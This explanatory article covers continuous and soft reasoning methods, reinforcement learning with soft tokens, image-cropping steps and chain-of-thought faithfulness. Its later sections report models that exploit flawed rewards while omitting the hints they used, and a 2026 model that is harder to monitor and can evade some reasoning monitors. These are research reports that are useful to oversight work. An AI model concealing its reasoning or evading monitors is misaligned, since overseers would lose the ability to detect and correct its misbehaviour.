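The ideal way to consider every line of reasoning would be to follow each possible chain of words and average the answers, weighted by the probability of each chain. Soft Thinking instead averages the words first and runs the model once. Zhang and colleagues justify this by treating the model as approximately linear, the same assumption that makes the soft loss close to the marginal-likelihood loss. If the model gives "wug" probability 0.6 and "zug" 0.4, and they lead to the right answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average over both chains is 0.58. A model that receives the blend (0.6, 0.4) might give a very different probability, because language models are far from linear.

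Blends are also unfamiliar inputs, since the model received only single tokens in training. Zhang and colleagues found that long runs of blends can make a model repeat itself, so they end the reasoning early when the model has been confident about its next token for several steps in a row.

### How Coconut learns

A continuous thought involves no discrete choice, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole chain. But training Coconut still requires written reasoning. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought need not encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps to predict what follows.

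They tested the method on school maths problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles like the one about Rex, in which the model has to find a path through many such statements. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens or thoughts the model produced.

| Method | Maths | Length | Logic puzzles | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
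| Coconut without gradual replacement | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Gradual removal of steps, no thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Trained to answer immediately | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

Continuous thoughts helped on maths, but written reasoning was more accurate. On the puzzles, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19.5 points, but a model with the same gradual training and no thoughts at all came within 1.5 points of Coconut. Most of Coconut's advantage on the puzzles therefore seems to come from the training schedule.

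Hao and colleagues nevertheless found signs that the thoughts represent several options at once. They made the model return to writing after one or two thoughts and measured the probability of each concept it could write next. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after one thought was "lempus", at only 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which the model could reach only through a different first step. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the first steps before going deeper into any. These probabilities show what a person can recover from the thoughts, but not whether the model needed the thoughts to answer.

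### Whether soft inputs carry several lines of reasoning

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Superposition?* by training Coconut models on the same kind of puzzle and measuring their accuracy with the thoughts removed. Some of the models started as pretrained language models, while others were trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task.

| Model | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
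|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained Coconut models hardly used their thoughts. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted each thought into probabilities for words, the final answer already dominated at the first thought. A model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next step at first and the final answer only at the end. They infer that the Coconut models found the answer directly from the question and then copied it from thought to thought. This fits Hao and colleagues' own finding that removing thoughts had little effect.

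The models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. At each step, they gave the highest probability to the correct next concept but kept a substantial share for other concepts reachable at that point. The thoughts therefore contained several options, which researchers call superposition. The fall to 13.8% probably overstates how much these options helped, because the original puzzles offer two answers and guessing between them would score 50%. Part of the drop may come from giving the model a sequence unlike any in its training.

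Superposition also seems to need wide vectors. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million parameters each. A two-layer model with 768 numbers per vector got 96.0% right, compared with 72.4% for a 12-layer model with 320 numbers per vector.

In the first results for Soft Thinking, Zhang and colleagues reported that the method raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four tests and shortened its output by 11.6%. But about two-thirds of the accuracy gain came from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where the score rose from 76.9% to 83.3%, a difference of about two problems out of 30.

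Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, using Zhang and colleagues' software on eight tests of maths, science and programming. They also included greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
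| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

Soft Thinking was less accurate than ordinary sampling for all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B from the same point with the full blend, with only its most probable token, and with only its second most probable token. Across nearly a million steps, the full blend usually led to almost the same predictions as the top token alone. The second token usually led to very different predictions, so it had little influence on the blend's result.

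They then looked inside the model with the logit lens, a method that converts the vectors at intermediate layers into probabilities for words. They blended pairs of tokens that led to different continuations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's continuation dominated and the second's faded. In the example of Rex, the model would start with both "wug" and "zug" and soon continue as if it had received only "wug".

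Most real blends contain little useful information beyond their most likely token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how evenly QwQ-32B spread its probabilities and found an average entropy of 0.18, roughly that of a blend of 95% one token and 5% another. When the model was less certain, it was often choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than between two ways to solve a problem.

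Besides peaked probabilities, learning to predict single tokens also seems to make a model settle on one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave equal blends of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a small pretrained model. Its predictions still became definite in the last layers, which did not happen in a copy with random parameters. The effect grew gradually over pretraining.

Later work has not restored support for the original claim. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to each problem, though one might expect such training to help a model that could hold several lines of reasoning at once. *SuperThoughts* (2026) reports that methods of this kind were designed for reasoning of about 20 to 60 tokens and did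 not work well in its own setting. The chains of thought in Zhang and colleagues' tests averaged several thousand tokens.

### Reinforcement learning with soft steps

Developers train current reasoning models mainly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding right answers. With ordinary tokens, the model can reason differently on each attempt because it samples its tokens at random. REINFORCE and its successors then make the tokens in successful attempts more likely.

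Soft Thinking and Coconut always produce the same chain of vectors for a given question, so there are no alternative chains to compare. Gradient descent could in principle train the whole chain from the reward or the correct answer, but each added step requires more memory. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that such constraints had limited Coconut to six steps.

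Butt and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to each blend. If m is the blend and x is the vector that the model receives after the noise, the log-probability of x is:

log p(x) = −‖x − m‖² / 2σ² + constant

Here ‖x − m‖ is the distance between the two vectors, and σ sets the amount of noise. In the example of Rex, suppose σ is 0.5 and the noise changes the blend from m = (0.6, 0.4) to x = (0.8, 0.3). The slope of the log-probability with respect to m is (x − m)/σ², or (0.8, −0.4). Training moves the blend in that direction, towards "wug" and away from "zug", if the reward for this attempt is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

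Butt and colleagues compared training with ordinary tokens, noisy blends and "fuzzy" tokens, which are single tokens plus noise. In training, the model made 32 attempts at each question, and the baseline for each attempt was the average reward of the other 31. The table shows results on 500 competition-style maths problems. The first figure is accuracy with one greedy attempt, and the second is the share of problems that at least one of 32 random attempts solved. All the models wrote ordinary tokens during the test, whatever they had used in training.

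| Model and training problems | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, similar problems | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Qwen 3B, similar problems | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |
| Llama 8B, easier problems | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |

With similar problems, training on soft blends gave slightly lower accuracy on a single attempt but at least as good a chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Butt and colleagues attribute this to more varied reasoning. In the last row, training on easier problems with ordinary tokens badly damaged the model's performance on harder ones, while noisy training did not. Fuzzy tokens worked about as well as blends in that case, so the noise may matter more than the blending.

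Butt and colleagues generally got the best results by training a model with noisy vectors and then having it write ordinary tokens. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also used blends of tokens mainly during training and ordinary tokens afterwards. A developer can therefore use soft steps for exploration during training and still have a model that writes its reasoning in words.

Other researchers have tried to keep the steps soft when the model runs. Wu and colleagues added the kind of noise used in Gumbel-Softmax to the probabilities and reported better results than with ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses such noise to train soft tokens by reinforcement learning, but warns that reasoning may degrade or repeat when the model receives unfamiliar blends. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) draws several tokens at each step and merges them, which also restores random variation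 between attempts.

### What a person can read in a continuous thought

Zhang and colleagues describe the output of Soft Thinking as highly readable. Writing down the most probable token at each step produces ordinary-looking text. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this text is a fairly good guide to what the model passes on, because the top token usually dominates the next prediction. This is true only because the blends are nearly discrete. If a model learned to use the whole blend, the top token would leave out part of the reasoning.

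Coconut's thoughts are harder to read because the model never converts them into words, though a researcher can still convert them afterwards. In one of Hao and colleagues' maths examples, the first thought corresponded to intermediate numbers in the calculation. On the logic puzzles, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues recovered the final answer from the thoughts of pretrained models. They recovered a mixture of possible next steps from the thoughts of models trained from scratch.

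These conversions recover only what resembles a word or number in the vocabulary, so they may miss information in a thought that has no short name. The removal test shows that a thought can also contain a readable answer without contributing to the model's answer.

Continuous thoughts also remove the limit on how many successive layers of processing a model can perform between written tokens. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so an ordinary version can perform at most 12. With six continuous thoughts, Coconut runs the network seven times before it starts its answer, which makes 84 layers with no words in between.

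### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

A chain of thought is almost always legible but not necessarily faithful. In early tests, researchers changed the text and checked whether the answer changed too. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists the usual changes as cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models could still reach the correct answer after some of these changes. The same paper reports that Turpin and colleagues got models to base their answers on superficial cues in the prompt and then justify them with unrelated reasoning.

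If an experimenter inserts a mistake into a model's reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the model may still be using its reasoning carefully, since it could have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Planting a cue gives clearer evidence, because the experimenter knows what changed the answer and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

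In most of these cases, the reasoning left out a hint that had demonstrably changed the answer. Those rates apply to hints planted in questions that a model can often answer in a few steps, so they do not show that three-quarters of ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. A model has to use the text for a long calculation that it can't complete within its layers, but it doesn't need the text to follow a hint that names an answer.

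*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the shared "yes" suggests that something other than the arguments determined both answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than ordinary ones on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

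### How training affects the text

Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning more faithful. It might, because a model that relies on its text to solve hard problems benefits from getting the text right. They rewarded a model for correct answers on difficult maths and programming tasks. The model acknowledged hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

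They also trained models on six tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, so that following a hint earned the reward even when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The reward depended only on the final answer, as it did for Mou and colleagues' table-reading network. An attempt that uses the hint and mentions it gets the same reward as one that uses it silently, so the reward doesn't encourage mentioning it.

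Rewarding the written reasoning itself could make it a less accurate account of the model's computation. If people or another model score the text on how sensible it looks, training favours plausible text whether or not it is accurate.

### Crops of an image

Some discrete steps in a chain of thought are pieces of an image instead of words. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can write the coordinates of a rectangle. Software then cuts that region out of the image, enlarges it and gives it back to the model, which continues its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 brought this method into wide use in 2025.

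A crop can give the model new information. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, but the model first receives a copy 1,000 pixels wide. A street sign 80 pixels wide shrinks to 20 and may be unreadable. If the model then crops a region 1,000 pixels wide around the sign from the original, it gets the sign at its full 80 pixels.

This is close to the early glimpse model, but training is simpler because the coordinates are ordinary tokens. A method like REINFORCE can make successful crops more likely in the same way it does successful words, without needing a gradient through the cropping and enlarging. *DeepEyes* (2025) trained a model to crop like this using rewards for its final answers, plus a bonus for correct answers reached using at least one crop.

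The bonus encourages useful crops but does not require them to be useful. If the model can already answer from the full picture, it gets the bonus for cropping any region. Someone reading the record would then see the model "inspect" part of the picture and answer correctly, although the inspection made no difference.

These systems also keep the full image, usually at lower resolution. Like AdaptiveNN's patches, a crop shows where the model got extra detail, but the model can still use the rest of the image.

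We can test whether an answer depends on a crop by changing the crop and letting the model continue. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this for models that had learned to mix pictures and text in their reasoning. Altering the visual steps hardly changed the answers, but altering the written steps changed them considerably, so the models seemed to rely mostly on their own text.

As with Serrano and Smith's erasures, an answer can stay the same after a crop is spoiled because the full picture contained the same evidence. Spoiling the crop is most informative when the model cannot read the detail without it, as with the small street sign. An unchanged answer would then mean that the model had guessed or used some other clue.

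### Monitorability in 2026

Developers now use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour as well as to explain answers. A chain of thought is monitorable if it contains the information an observer needs to detect such behaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites earlier findings that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

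Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, partly supports that concern. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, Astra-class models could evade some monitors of their reasoning.

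The decline also appears in the company's standard tests. These measure how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack also quotes a finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

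OpenAI reports two findings that limit this conclusion. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, as a selector would if it encoded an answer in its choice of words. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, if those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could have reduced their number.

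Astra's architecture raised a separate worry. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Like continuous thoughts, this allows longer hidden calculations, but the model still writes a discrete token after each set of loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, clarified that the hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's.

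Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. A model with more loops may need fewer written steps, so more of its calculation would happen where nobody can read it. He adds that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a discussion forum post, describes an informal attempt to measure this hidden capacity. A model has to follow a series of small sums, each using earlier results, and give the final value without writing any reasoning. The series on which Astra succeeded half the time were about four times as long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. According to the post, this result alone proves nothing. Astra may have more hidden depth than Pachocki's statement suggests, or it may use a similar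 depth more efficiently.

Outsiders could settle such questions more easily if companies published the relevant figures. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research proposes a standard measure of how much step-by-step calculation a model can do without writing it down, and asks companies to share information about how much their designs allow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research, but that its results with Astra also show the need for auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.
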